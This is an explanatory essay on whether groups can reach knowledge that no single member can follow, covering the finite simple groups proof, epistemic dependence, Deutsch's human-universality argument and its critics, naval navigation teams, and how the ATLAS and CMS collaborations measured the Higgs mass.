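# Can a group understand what none of its members can follow? Human universality and the expert knowledge repository argument

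## What is the argument, and what do "know", "follow" and "understand" mean in it?

The expert knowledge repository argument ("repository argument" for short) is about how far human understanding can reach. It starts from the observation that groups make and use knowledge that no single member could work through from beginning to end. Its conclusion is that a group can reach further than any one mind can follow, because the group can store, trust and combine pieces that different experts understand. People appeal to it when they ask whether a mind more powerful than a human one could grasp things that humanity never will, and what machines could discover without any person following the work.

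The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem of algebra, is a good example of such knowledge. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations of a cube, and the simple groups are those that do not break down into smaller ones. The theorem lists every finite simple group, in three broad kinds plus 26 exceptions. The statement fits in a sentence, but according to *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026), the proof fills 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages, spread over some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians. Mathematicians have in principle checked each article, but the whole is difficult or impossible for anyone to understand. A participant in *Last Person Standing* (2009), an online discussion of the theorem, wondered whether later mathematicians would use the result with misgiving once nobody was left alive who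 understood the proof fully. The worry makes sense only if people can use a result without understanding it.

### Knowing, following, understanding and using

Knowing that something is true is often easy. On the traditional analysis, a person knows a claim when it is true, they believe it, and their belief is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining just by opening their eyes, but has no idea why it is raining or when it will stop. This kind of knowledge can consist of single, unconnected facts.

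To follow a proof, a design or a line of reasoning is to go through every step oneself and see why each holds. This is slow, and a student who has checked and agreed with every line of a long proof may still be unable to say which assumptions the result mainly depends on.

Understanding means grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would change if a part were different. Many philosophers tie understanding to such abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never met and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The philosopher Alison Hills speaks of "cognitive control", which a person may lack if they have merely heard that one thing is so because of another. They may repeat the sentence correctly but have only a dim sense of how the two are related. Sullivan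 (2018), in *Understanding: not know-how*, agrees that understanding involves abilities, but argues that these are the cognitive abilities ordinary knowledge requires, not practical skills. On either view, a practical test is to ask a question whose answer the person has never heard. Such a test is useful because people are poor judges of their own understanding. According to the psychologist Frank Keil, we often think we understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when we are badly mistaken.

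Using asks for less. A person can use a drug or a theorem if they can reliably get the right result with it.

Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, illustrates the difference between knowing, understanding and following. A nurse knows that it prevents clots and can use it, giving the right dose at the right time and watching for bruising. A pharmacist understands that it works by interfering with the body's recycling of vitamin K, which the liver needs to make clotting proteins. He can therefore predict that a new food supplement rich in vitamin K will weaken the drug's effect, even if nobody has told him about that supplement. A chemist at the factory can follow the synthesis, reaction by reaction, without knowing what dose to give a patient. Each is competent, but none could just take over from the others. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) make the general point in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*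 that whether someone's understanding is adequate depends on who they are, what they are trying to understand and for what purpose, although what is true does not depend on any of this.

All three also believe that warfarin prevents clots, and very likely none of them ran a trial. The patient is in a weaker position still, since doctors treat people without passing on everything they know, as a researcher quoted by the Illinois News Bureau pointed out. This is called epistemic dependence, which means believing something with good reason because someone else has the evidence for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that such a belief can be rational even when the believer has not made the inquiry, could not make it, cannot judge the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. He thought that denying this would oddly imply that the more a culture knows, the less rational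 its members' beliefs become. But he added that a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

Hardwig also held that someone who believes a claim on an expert's word has no evidence for the claim itself, only evidence that the expert knows the subject. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* is a reply that rejects this "no-evidence thesis". The repository argument can hold whichever side is right, since both allow that the belief may be reasonable.

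Knowledge seems easier to pass along such a chain than understanding. I can give you my knowledge that the next train leaves at 4:15 by telling you. But some philosophers, including Linda Zagzebski, think that each person has to grasp something first-hand to understand it. Others point to cases where understanding is easy to pass on. If you ask why I am late and I say "traffic", you now understand why, provided you already know how traffic delays people. An outsider to a 10,000-page proof lacks the background needed to understand it in this way.

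### The argument in steps

With these words fixed, the argument has three premises and a conclusion. Each is open to a different kind of doubt.

1. Each expert understands a piece of the whole. The doubt here is that a piece may have no expert behind it. Some techniques have worked for generations although nobody knew why their steps were needed, and machines now supply steps that people have not worked out for themselves.
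2. The group can store a piece and vouch for it, so that the piece stays usable when its author is absent or dead. How far this holds depends on how real teams keep records and check one another's work.
3. Other people can build on a piece without following it. Teams plainly do this. Whether enough people, each seeing only a small part, could carry out any reasoning at all is a much stronger claim, and attempts to make people reason in isolated steps bear on it.
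4. So the group reaches results that no member follows. One can still ask whether a group can know something that none of its members could work out, and whether it understands the result or its members only trust one another.

Quartz's *Cognitive science shows that humans are smarter as a group* illustrates the first premise outside mathematics, using surgery. A surgeon who has mastered an operation may be unable to choose the anaesthetic or plan the physiotherapy afterwards. The operation also depends on the laboratories that developed the technique and the engineers who designed the instruments. Nobody has anything close to the knowledge needed for all of it.

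Nielsen (2008), in *Science beyond individual understanding*, came close to stating the whole argument. He contrasted Edwin Hubble with the physicists of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In the 1920s, Hubble could master the telescope, the spectroscopy and the physics behind his discovery that the universe is expanding. Nielsen predicted that if the collider's physicists found the Higgs particle, no single person would be able to explain the discovery as Hubble could explain his. A large group would together claim to understand the separate pieces and how they fit.

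Nielsen also narrowed the claim. Many people understand what the Higgs particle is, but no one person can understand the whole justification for believing that it exists. He also excluded cases where there is simply too much information to memorise. Nobody has memorised the human genome, but some people understand all the techniques used to read it and lack only the rote work. Nielsen thinks the classification and the accelerator differ because they involve too many distinct deep ideas for one person to master. That is a judgement about how hard the ideas are, and a cleverer proof could overturn it.

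### A proof in ten pieces

Suppose that a theorem has a proof in ten lemmas (intermediate results) and that ten people divide the work. Person 1 proves lemma 1 from the axioms, person 2 proves that lemma 1 implies lemma 2, and so on up to person 10, whose lemma is the theorem itself. Suppose too that the background for any one lemma takes ten years to learn, so nobody will live long enough to follow all ten.

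Person 7 has followed the proof of lemma 7 from lemma 6 and can defend every line of it. She believes lemma 6 because person 6 vouches for it, and person 6 relies on person 5. So she knows that lemma 7 is true partly through her own work and partly by relying on six other people, some of whom she may never have met. Person 1 depends on nobody for lemma 1 but only hears about the theorem from others. Person 10 announces the theorem but has followed only a tenth of its proof.

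The group can assert the theorem. If lemma 1 is true and the nine implications are valid, the theorem is true, whether or not anyone has them all in mind at once. How confident the group should be is a separate question, and the second premise matters for answering it. If each person's piece has a 99 per cent chance of being sound, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 per cent. If a second reader catches nine mistakes out of ten, that chance rises to about 99 per cent. For 500 pieces, roughly the number of articles in the classification, the chance is less than 1 per cent without a second reader and about 61 per cent with one.

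These figures are only illustrative, and people can often repair a mistake in one piece of a proof without losing the theorem. The classification needed a similar repair. The mathematicians involved agreed around 1980 that they had finished, but one major part, the "quasithin" case, rested on partial and unpublished work. Remmert and Waldecker recount that Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed that gap only in 2004, and Nielsen puts the repair at 1,300 pages.

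Nobody in the group of ten grasps how the theorem follows from the axioms. Suppose an outsider asks whether the theorem would survive a weaker assumption in lemma 2. Person 2 can work out what happens to lemma 2, person 3 must then work out what happens to lemma 3, and so on through person 10, so it takes nine people to produce an answer. That answer may well be correct. The question is the sort that tests understanding, and no member could have answered it alone. Philosophers disagree about whether this means the group itself understands.

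Hardwig described a smaller chain with the same structure, made up of five people, and asked whether any of them knows the conclusion. He saw two ways to maintain that the conclusion is known. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know, or the community knows it and no individual does. He thought the only alternative was to deny that most cooperative research produces knowledge.

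Real projects often include someone with the whole picture in mind, whom the toy example leaves out. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for the classification. Its first steps were to suppose that some finite simple group was missing from the list, take the smallest such group and divide the possibilities into cases. Gorenstein explained which cases existing papers covered, which were wide open and where he expected trouble. Remmert and Waldecker argue that a proof on this scale needs at least one person who sees the whole picture, and that Gorenstein was such a person from the 1970s until his death in 1992.

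If a coordinator like him joins the ten, he can explain why the theorem comes down to those ten lemmas, although he may not have followed the proof of a single one. He would then understand something of the whole, but the repository argument needs only the weaker claim that nobody follows it, which would still be true.

### Two uses of the argument

One use of the repository argument is to defend universality, the claim that a human mind, given enough time and external memory, can come to understand anything that any mind can understand. One objection is that real people have far too little time and attention to understand everything. The reply from the repository argument is that many people can divide among themselves what one person cannot take in. There would then be no limit to what humanity as a whole could understand, and a more powerful mind would only understand the same things faster.

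The numbered premises establish that a group can go beyond what one member follows, but not that nothing lies beyond the group. That conclusion also requires the premise that every truth open to any mind can be divided into pieces that a person can follow. Examples like the classification support this premise only weakly, because they are all successes. If a problem could not be divided this way, there would be no 500 articles to point to. The ten-lemma proof doesn't support the premise either, because I invented it with the shortness of life as its only obstacle, and the defender of universality has already asked for unlimited time.

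The other use applies the argument to machines. If nobody needs to follow the whole, machines could replace the people who contribute the pieces. They might also build their own stores of knowledge, and larger ones, by working faster and in greater numbers. Nielsen made part of this argument in 2008. He expected discoveries that no individual, and perhaps no group of people, would understand, though a group and its networked computers would understand them together. This bothered him because peer review works well when one scientist can explain to another what was done. Where that is impossible, he feared that systematic mistakes might distort collective conclusions, as they do in a market before a crash.

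To defend universality, one needs a first premise on which some human understands each piece, because a store of pieces that no human understands is no evidence about the reach of human understanding. Anyone extending the argument to machines can require only that the pieces be right. Zhu and colleagues treat a repository containing an answer as a resource. Their definition of collective understanding also requires people with complementary understanding who can find and combine the relevant expertise, examine disagreements and keep this ability as members come and go. By that standard, a million correct machine-made lemmas that no person had read would add to what humanity could assert, and perhaps to what it could use, but not to what it understood.

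## Could one person understand anything that can be understood?

The physicist David Deutsch, the founder of quantum computing, thinks so. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that human beings can explain anything that can be explained. If this is true of individuals, then a group like the one behind the classification only makes up for its members' short lives and limited memories.

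In an earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch had already answered the obvious objection that there is far too much for one person to know. Understanding depends on having the right concepts and theories, and a good theory removes the need to learn a long list of facts. Nobody could memorise all the recorded observations of the planets, but many astronomers understand the planets' motions as fully as anyone does, because one theory, general relativity, covers them all.

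### What a universal machine can do

Deutsch bases his case on an idea from the theory of computing. A Turing machine, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol in one square, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes there, which way it moves and which of a few internal states it enters next.

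Suppose the tape holds a row of strokes and the machine has two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", and at every stroke it switches state and moves right. When it reaches a blank square, it stops, in "even" if the number of strokes is even and in "odd" if not. Even for a million strokes, it only has to store its current state.

Turing showed that a machine with one fixed table of rules can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. This universal Turing machine reads a description of the other machine and its input from the tape, then carries out that machine's steps one by one, though it may need much more time and tape. Ordinary computers are universal in this sense, except that their memory is finite. Unlike a machine built only for adding, a universal machine can play chess if it is given a new program. According to Times Higher Education's review of *The Beginning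 of Infinity*, Deutsch regards this "jump to universality" as a seminal moment in human culture.

A person with a pencil can do the same job. To apply the even-odd table to strokes on paper, you need to remember only the current state, and you could write that down too. Someone who can follow simple rules can therefore carry out any computation, given enough paper, time and patience. The paper helps only by storing what the person would otherwise have to remember between steps, so their memory no longer limits what they can compute.

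### Deutsch's argument

In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why artificial minds would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. Deutsch's answer, together with what he has said elsewhere, gives an argument with five premises.

1. Every mind runs on some physical object, and a universal computer can mimic any physical object. In Naval's *Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch calls computation "physically universal" for this reason.
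2. A human brain is itself a universal computer. It can run any program that another mind runs, if it has enough speed and memory.
3. People can add speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.
4. No special organ puts a concept out of reach. Suppose that mathematical insight, or love, needs a piece of brain that some people lack. That piece affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that worked out which signals to send could replace it.
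5. There is no way of creating knowledge more powerful than the human one. Deutsch told Naval (2023), in another interview titled *David Deutsch*, that to assume one is equivalent to invoking the supernatural, which he thinks always makes for a bad explanation.

David Deutsch concludes that people are "universal explainers". *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay about his ideas, quotes him as saying that there can be only one type of person. If so, minds would differ in speed, memory and what they have learned, but not in what they could eventually explain.

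Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, where people cannot total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented an algorithm for a quantum computer. Deutsch replied that so many people could not all have defective brains, so the difference must lie in their "software", meaning their ideas, culture and wants. He compared them to a man he knows who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. Patel countered that identical twins raised apart have very similar IQ scores, which looks more like a difference in hardware. Deutsch answered that such studies leave countless other influences uncontrolled, including ways of treating children that nobody has identified. That is possible, but he named no particular influence, and the twin studies remain a difficulty for his argument.

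### From carrying out a step to understanding it

The first four premises concern what a brain can carry out, and a further step is needed to reach what a person can understand. Someone discussing Deutsch on an internet forum questioned that step using his own childhood. As an adult, he knew something of what group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, implies for the physics of semiconductors. In kindergarten, he already knew basic arithmetic and could have learned to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He could have carried out each operation, but he would have had no idea why he was doing any of it or how it related to anything else. If he had forgotten part of it, he could not have worked it out again and might not even have noticed the loss.

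This child couldn't tell you what would happen in a slightly different semiconductor, so he fails the test for understanding. Similarly, someone can apply the even-odd table perfectly and never realise that it has anything to do with even numbers. Another person on the forum gave the example of the Ackermann function, which takes two numbers and grows so fast that nobody could ever write out its value for 5 and 5. With an infinite notebook and infinite time, you could compute that value and still have nothing to say about it, whereas a mathematician can explain why the function grows so fast without computing the value.

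Deutsch can reply that he means running a program as part of one's own thinking, not working through it by hand. He holds that a mind is a program, and in an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website he insists that this is literally true, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. On this view, an alien that understands a theory does so by running a certain program. A human brain with enough memory could run that program as part of its own thinking, whereas the child only had rules to apply.

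This reply saves the argument but changes its subject, because the person who runs the alien's program comes to understand the theory by partly becoming the alien. The man on the forum accepted that if better hardware slowly merged with his brain, his future self might understand anything, though that self could not necessarily explain it to him now.

Deutsch's own remarks about apes raise the same difficulty. He told Patel that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could probably give it a fully human intellect, although its memory is much smaller than ours. So, by his own account, suitable hardware is not enough to make an animal an explainer. Humans differ from apes in the program they already run. Turing's result does not establish how far that program can develop on its own, because it concerns computers running programs they are given, and an explainer has to come up with explanations.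 The claim that no form of explaining is superior to the human kind therefore rests mostly on the fifth premise.

### Short lives and long explanations

Deutsch accepts that "any program" has practical limits. He told Patel that they would both probably be dead in a hundred years, which limits how many conversations they could have. He also mentioned the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible trips, and a computer checking a billion a second would need about two years. With 30 cities it would need about 10,000 times the age of the universe. Faster methods exist, but none is known to be fast for every large set of cities. These limits don't count against universality, because universality only compares humans with other minds, and the limits apply to aliens and machines too.

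Working memory, the small amount a person can keep in mind at once, is a more serious problem. Paper can store an explanation of any length, but to understand why something is true, a person often has to see several parts of the explanation together. People cope by combining many parts into one concept, as general relativity does for the planets. Whether this can be done for every explanation is an open question. If an explanation had 10,000 parts, each affecting all the others, a reader could check the roughly 50 million connections one at a time and still not see why the whole thing works.

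More time would not necessarily help. Suppose that each piece of a theory takes ten years to learn and fades from memory fifty years later. Even an immortal person could never remember more than about five pieces at once, because the first would fade by the time they learned a sixth. They could relearn it from their notes, but other pieces would fade in the meantime. They would need a bigger memory. Deutsch would readily allow that, but then his claim is again about an enhanced human, not the kind of person who exists now.

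### Chimpanzees, humans and civilisations

In 2022 somebody defended universality online by comparing chimpanzees, humans and a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind far more capable than any human. Human civilisation builds aircraft, launches rockets and sends accurate messages over long distances. A chimpanzee civilisation could not do any of this, however long it lasted. The writer could not think of anything useful that a superintelligence could do but humans could not do within the lifetime of the universe. A superintelligence might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries, but humans could solve the same problems. The writer defines one kind of mind as more powerful than another only if it can learn to solve a wider class of real-world problems in a finite time.

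The writer explained that "humans" here meant human civilisation, not an individual scientist, and that this civilisation had to do it without building machines as intelligent as people. Without the second condition, the claim would be trivial. As someone replied, if help from computers counts, people can by definition solve anything that a machine they build can solve.

The claim is much easier to believe about a civilisation than about one brain, but a civilisation's achievements are weaker evidence of what one brain can understand. A great many people developed rockets over centuries, and they could have done so even if none of them understood a whole rocket.

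Critics also asked where universality begins. If a person either has it or lacks it, people who never master decimals despite years of schooling seem to lack it. The usual answer was that they only needed more time. One supporter asked readers whether they would really fail to understand a theorem by Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, if that were their sole purpose in life and they had everything they needed, including immediate access to experts. Many of them might well succeed, but with experts always available, their success wouldn't show what one mind can do alone.

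Another reply used the board game Go. Sometimes the only good answer to why one move is better than another is that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, rates it higher. If the full reason is a huge calculation with no shorter summary, people can use the answer without understanding it. This counts against the claim that humans can understand the same things, though not against the claim that they can solve the same problems.

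The argument also relies on what humans can think of. The writer doubted that problems beyond us might be impossible for us even to imagine, since human languages seem able to describe any problem, including ones we can't solve. But a chimpanzee listing what chimpanzees can't do would not mention rockets. We might fail to name anything beyond us even if such things existed, just as we would if they didn't.

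### The case for closure

The philosopher Colin McGinn thinks that at least one thing is beyond human understanding. His *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. He imagines a mind that works as David Hume thought ours does, with every idea copied from sense impressions. This mind could never form the idea of an atom, so it might notice that ice melts and wonder why, but never be able to find out.

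McGinn argues that we are in this position with consciousness. Some natural property of the brain must account for it, and we have two ways of looking for that property. Introspection shows us our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. Perception shows us the brain, but only as something spread out in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain an experience. We also cannot infer the missing property from what we perceive, because explaining physical observations of the brain only requires more physical properties, never the one that explains consciousness.

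According to McGinn, greater speed and memory would not help. He says our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and still fail if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection. Deutsch's third premise therefore does not address McGinn's argument.

McGinn thinks that the correct theory of consciousness is as ordinary as our theory of how the liver makes bile, but that we cannot reach it, so he is not appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch's fifth premise equates "humans cannot explain this" with "this has no natural explanation", but McGinn denies that the second follows from the first. Deutsch would need a separate argument that humans can understand any natural explanation.

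McGinn's example of consciousness might still be compatible with universality, the claim that humans can understand whatever any mind can. He distinguishes relative closure, where some other possible mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Only relative closure conflicts with universality. McGinn leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, but says he would not be surprised if no possible mind could solve the problem.

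The linguist Noam Chomsky argues more generally that human understanding has limits. He divides questions into "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, and "mysteries", which are beyond them. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of such limits a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let us grow arms and legs prevent us from growing wings, and he expects our mental abilities to have similar limits. Rats cannot learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Which questions are mysteries depends on the organism, so a differently built intelligence might find ours easy.

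Chomsky also replies directly to Deutsch that the search for better explanations may well be infinite, but infinite is not the same as limitless. There are infinitely many English sentences, and none of them is Greek. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from endless progress that nothing lies out of reach. But neither it nor the analogy with limbs shows that some true explanation is out of reach. A universal Turing machine also has a fixed structure, yet it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can.

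### Extending a limited mind

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, replied to McGinn that being unable to make sense of a theory is different from being unable to arrive at it. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, developed the point by distinguishing representational closure, where a species can never form an accurate theory of some part of the world, from imaginative closure, where it has the theory but cannot grasp it intuitively. They object that McGinn claims the first but offers evidence only for the second, such as our bewilderment when we think about mind and brain. Quantum mechanics bewilders us too, yet physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. The example shows that bewilderment is poor evidence of representational closure, but the objection is not quite fair to McGinn, whose argument about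 perception and introspection concerns how we form concepts.

Their example of a theory without a mental picture is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Nobody can visualise one the way we visualise a cube, but anyone can work out how many edges it has. Dragging a square through space makes a cube, with four edges from the square's starting position, four from its final position and four traced by its corners. Dragging a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract, with 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. The same reasoning gives 80 edges in five dimensions. Someone who can do this can answer new questions and explain why the answers are right, so they understand something about tesseracts even though they can't picture one.

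An accurate representation does not always bring that much understanding. Boudry and colleagues point out that no scientist could model the climate with an unaided brain, and that scientists rely on mathematical models and computers to do it. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, similarly suggested that "externalized deductions" by computer could get round the limits of short-term memory. They can, but people who get a correct forecast from a simulation may be as ignorant of the reason for it as the child with his symbols.

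Boudry and colleagues mainly object that pessimists consider the brain in isolation. Detectors turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into something people can see or hear, writing extends memory, and people can draw on one another's minds. Scientists can combine these aids with no obvious limit. An alien who studied humans 40,000 years ago might have concluded that they would never understand curved space, because they had evolved among slow, medium-sized objects. The alien would have been wrong, although human biology has hardly changed since. Metaphors can also build on one another. Newton explained the orbits of planets by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later used the solar system as a model for the atom.

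People also get used to strange ideas. Boudry and colleagues cite the discoveries that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space, and they expect some of modern physics to become more intuitive too. Chomsky draws the opposite lesson. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, and Chomsky thinks physicists never came to understand this but settled for intelligible theories of a world that remained unintelligible. Each side has a point. A student of Newton's theory can say how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were heavier, which is a kind of understanding, but cannot say why masses attract. Einstein later explained gravity through the curvature of space and time, so that question did not stay unanswered.

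If human understanding has limits, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get gradually harder rather than stop suddenly. They ask those who call a problem an unsolvable mystery to show that no possible combination of aids, including future ones, would bring us any closer to solving it. Nobody could show that, but this wouldn't prove Deutsch right. Boudry and colleagues claim less than he does, and accept that some theories may one day be too hard for anyone to grasp.

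### Where universality needs the group, and what could refute it

In principle, Deutsch's argument requires only one person with endless time and a growing memory. With mortal people, it requires a group to share the learning and to supply most of the concepts and notation, since nobody invents more than a little of what they use. The alien 40,000 years ago was mistaken because it judged humans by their brains and overlooked what they would build up together.

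But a group cannot make up for a concept that none of its members can form. A hundred of McGinn's Humean minds could divide the study of ice among themselves, keep excellent records and check each other's work, but none would ever contribute the idea of an atom. If humans are closed to something in this way, more humans won't help unless some tool or notation gives one of them the missing idea. McGinn does grant that mathematical concepts seem to depend on neither perception nor introspection, and he can just about conceive of a mind that thought about the brain and consciousness in the same way. He expects such a mind to be very different from ours, although we do have mathematical concepts.

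In Nielsen's example of the Higgs particle, Boudry and colleagues credit the scientific community with an understanding that its individual members lack. Even if they are right, that is no evidence that one person could understand the whole discovery.

It is hard to say what could refute universality. An unsolved problem wouldn't, because the claim allows unlimited time. Deutsch told Naval that "we have what it takes" to solve our problems but that we may still fail through bad choices, so failure wouldn't refute him either. When individuals cannot learn something, he can usually blame their software. A claim that a particular problem is beyond human understanding is easier to refute, since anyone who solves the problem refutes it. John Locke thought the true science of matter was beyond us, and McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong about physics.

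The best evidence against universality would be another mind that plainly understood something, answered every question we could test, and tried for generations to teach it to us without success. A defender could still ask for more time, but granting it would become less and less reasonable. A version of the claim with a deadline would be easier to test, for example that whenever a machine proves a theorem, some team of mathematicians can learn to explain the proof within twenty years.

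## How do teams reach results that no member can follow from start to finish?

People who divide a long task have to pass results to each other. A result may be a three-digit number on the bridge of a ship, an energy with a margin of error in a physics experiment, or a published theorem in mathematics. Whoever receives it can use it without repeating the work behind it, but if it is wrong, someone working on a later step has to notice.

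### Fixing a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins treats a US Navy ship's navigation team and its instruments as one computing system. One person usually navigates alone. Near a port, there may be more to calculate than one person can manage, so a team takes over (Seifert and Hutchins, *Learning from Error*). On the ship Hutchins calls the *Palau*, up to ten people worked out its position about every three minutes (Keller and Bazerman, 1996, *Review Symposium*).

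At an agreed moment, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, aim telescopic sights at three landmarks the team has chosen. Each sight shows the landmark and a scale of degrees from the gyrocompass, which finds true north with a spinning wheel instead of a magnet. A bearing taker who sees a lighthouse lined up with 127 reports that number over the intercom. The recorder, on the bridge, writes it in a log and repeats it aloud. The plotter sets a hoey, a protractor with a long arm, to 127 degrees, lays it against the lighthouse on the chart and draws a line. The ship must be somewhere on that line. The other two bearings give two more lines, and the ship is where the three lines meet. Meanwhile, someone else measures the depth of the water, and the navigator and an assistant supervise and give orders to the helmsman.

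Each of these people sees only a small part of the work. Seifert and Hutchins noticed that a bearing taker may treat a bearing as a string of digits without ever thinking of it as a direction. The recorder also handles only digits. The plotter turns them back into a direction, but can do so without seeing the lighthouse. The senior members may have experience of every job, but nobody is aware of everything happening at a given moment.

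The chart and instruments let the plotter find the position without doing most of the mathematics. Calculating it from the bearings and the landmarks' coordinates would mean solving simultaneous equations with sines and cosines, but the plotter only draws lines and looks where they cross. This works because surveyors measured the coast years earlier and chart makers printed the landmarks in the right places. Hutchins describes this as computing in advance, and argues that a person with such a tool has abilities radically different from those of the person alone. The chart also satisfies the repository argument's second premise, since a plotter who could not survey a coast can use the work of surveyors who are long dead.

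The plotting procedure also exposes mistakes. Two lines that are not parallel always cross somewhere, so with only two bearings, a wrong number would give a position with no sign of error. With three, the lines form a small triangle, and a mistake makes it larger. If the lighthouse is two nautical miles away, an error of one degree moves its line by about 65 metres, which the plotter may not notice. Reading 127 as 137 moves it by about 640 metres. The plotter will then see that there is a mistake, although the triangle alone does not show which bearing is wrong.

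Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in every team they observed. The teams caught and corrected nearly all of these errors themselves, so anyone who saw only the finished positions would not have suspected them. They could do this partly because novices start by gathering readings and are later promoted to processing them, so the person who discovers a bad bearing has usually taken bearings too and can guess what went wrong. People also overhear one another and correct mistakes outside their own jobs. Some ships add an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches for errors.

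Dividing the work can also let errors go unnoticed. Bearing takers who think only in digits pass on numbers that they would recognise as absurd if they thought of them as directions. Seifert and Hutchins suggested putting the full 360-degree circle in front of them as a reminder. More generally, Pilgrim, Morford and colleagues (2025) note in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* that groups have more information, memory and processing capacity than individuals, but also have to coordinate. Hutchins found in computer simulations of groups that more communication was not always better.

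The *Palau* team also had to reorganise itself without a plan. A breakdown disabled the ship's gyrocompass as it was entering harbour. After that, a sight gave only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow. To turn this into a true bearing, someone had to add the ship's heading on the magnetic compass, that compass's known error, and the difference between magnetic and true north. With a heading of 40 degrees, corrections of 2 and 14, and a landmark 75 degrees to the right of the bow, the bearing is 131 degrees. Working out three landmarks separately takes nine additions. But the first three numbers are the same for every landmark, so adding them once and reusing the total reduces this to five.

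In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) describes a team that, after a rather chaotic search, settled into a stable new division of labour of the kind a designer might have chosen. He argues that much of it came from individuals adapting to whatever was in front of them, and that the organisation discovered the solution before any of its members did. A more cautious version of this claim is that people were already using the arrangement before anyone had worked out the whole of it.

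### Measuring the mass of the Higgs particle

An experienced navigator could probably follow a whole position fix, given more time than a moving ship allows. But in a large physics experiment, no one has done all the jobs or would have time to learn them.

ATLAS and CMS are experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, each with its own detector and roughly 3,000 scientists. In May 2015 they published a joint measurement of the Higgs particle's mass in *Physical Review Letters*. The paper had 5,154 authors, whose names and institutions took up 24 of its 33 pages.

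A Higgs particle decays far too quickly for a detector to record it directly. Physicists calculate its mass from what it decays into, for example two photons. If the photons have energies E₁ and E₂ and fly apart at an angle θ, the mass m is given by

m² = 2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ),

in units where the speed of light is 1. Any physicist on the experiment can follow this formula. Very few can follow how an electrical pulse in the detector becomes a reliable value for E₁. Yet the result depends heavily on it. If every photon energy came out 0.1 per cent too high, the mass would be 0.1 per cent too high as well, or about 0.125 GeV (a proton has a mass of a little under 1 GeV). That is slightly more than the 0.11 GeV that the paper allowed for all systematic errors together.

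Several groups therefore vouch for different parts of the measurement. The people who run each part of the detector look for faults, such as a module that lost power for ten minutes, and mark which stretches of data are fit to use. Analysts use only collisions from the approved stretches.

Calibration groups then correct the energies using the Z boson, a particle whose mass earlier experiments had measured as 91.19 GeV, to within a few thousandths of a GeV. When a Z boson decays into two electrons, the physicists calculate its mass from the energies the detector recorded. If the average is 91.0 GeV, the energy scale is too low, and they raise it until the average matches the known mass. They then use simulations to help apply the correction to photons, and estimate the remaining error.

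An analyst on the Higgs measurement receives a list of approved data and a table of corrections with their uncertainties. The uncertainties matter as much to her as the corrections, because she uses them to allow for mistakes other people may have made. She doesn't need to know how anybody built the detector, or even exactly how the calibration group arrived at its numbers.

The collaboration starts reviewing an analysis long before it submits the paper to a journal. The analysts write an internal note, much more detailed than the published paper, and defend it to colleagues who work on related measurements. The collaboration also appoints a few members from outside the analysis to examine it (an editorial board in ATLAS, an analysis review committee in CMS). These reviewers can demand further checks and hold the paper back. Once they are satisfied, a draft goes to the whole collaboration.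 Any member can comment, and the analysts have to reply before the experiment's leaders approve submission. In many analyses, the physicists also settle their method before they look at the data that will give the answer, so that they can't adjust the method towards the result they hope for.

These reviewers can do more than an outside referee, who has neither the raw data nor the software. But they use the same calibrations as the analysts and may miss the same errors. A second experiment with a different detector gives better protection. ATLAS measures photon energies with lead plates in liquid argon, while CMS uses lead tungstate crystals, so a fault peculiar to one is unlikely to recur in the other.

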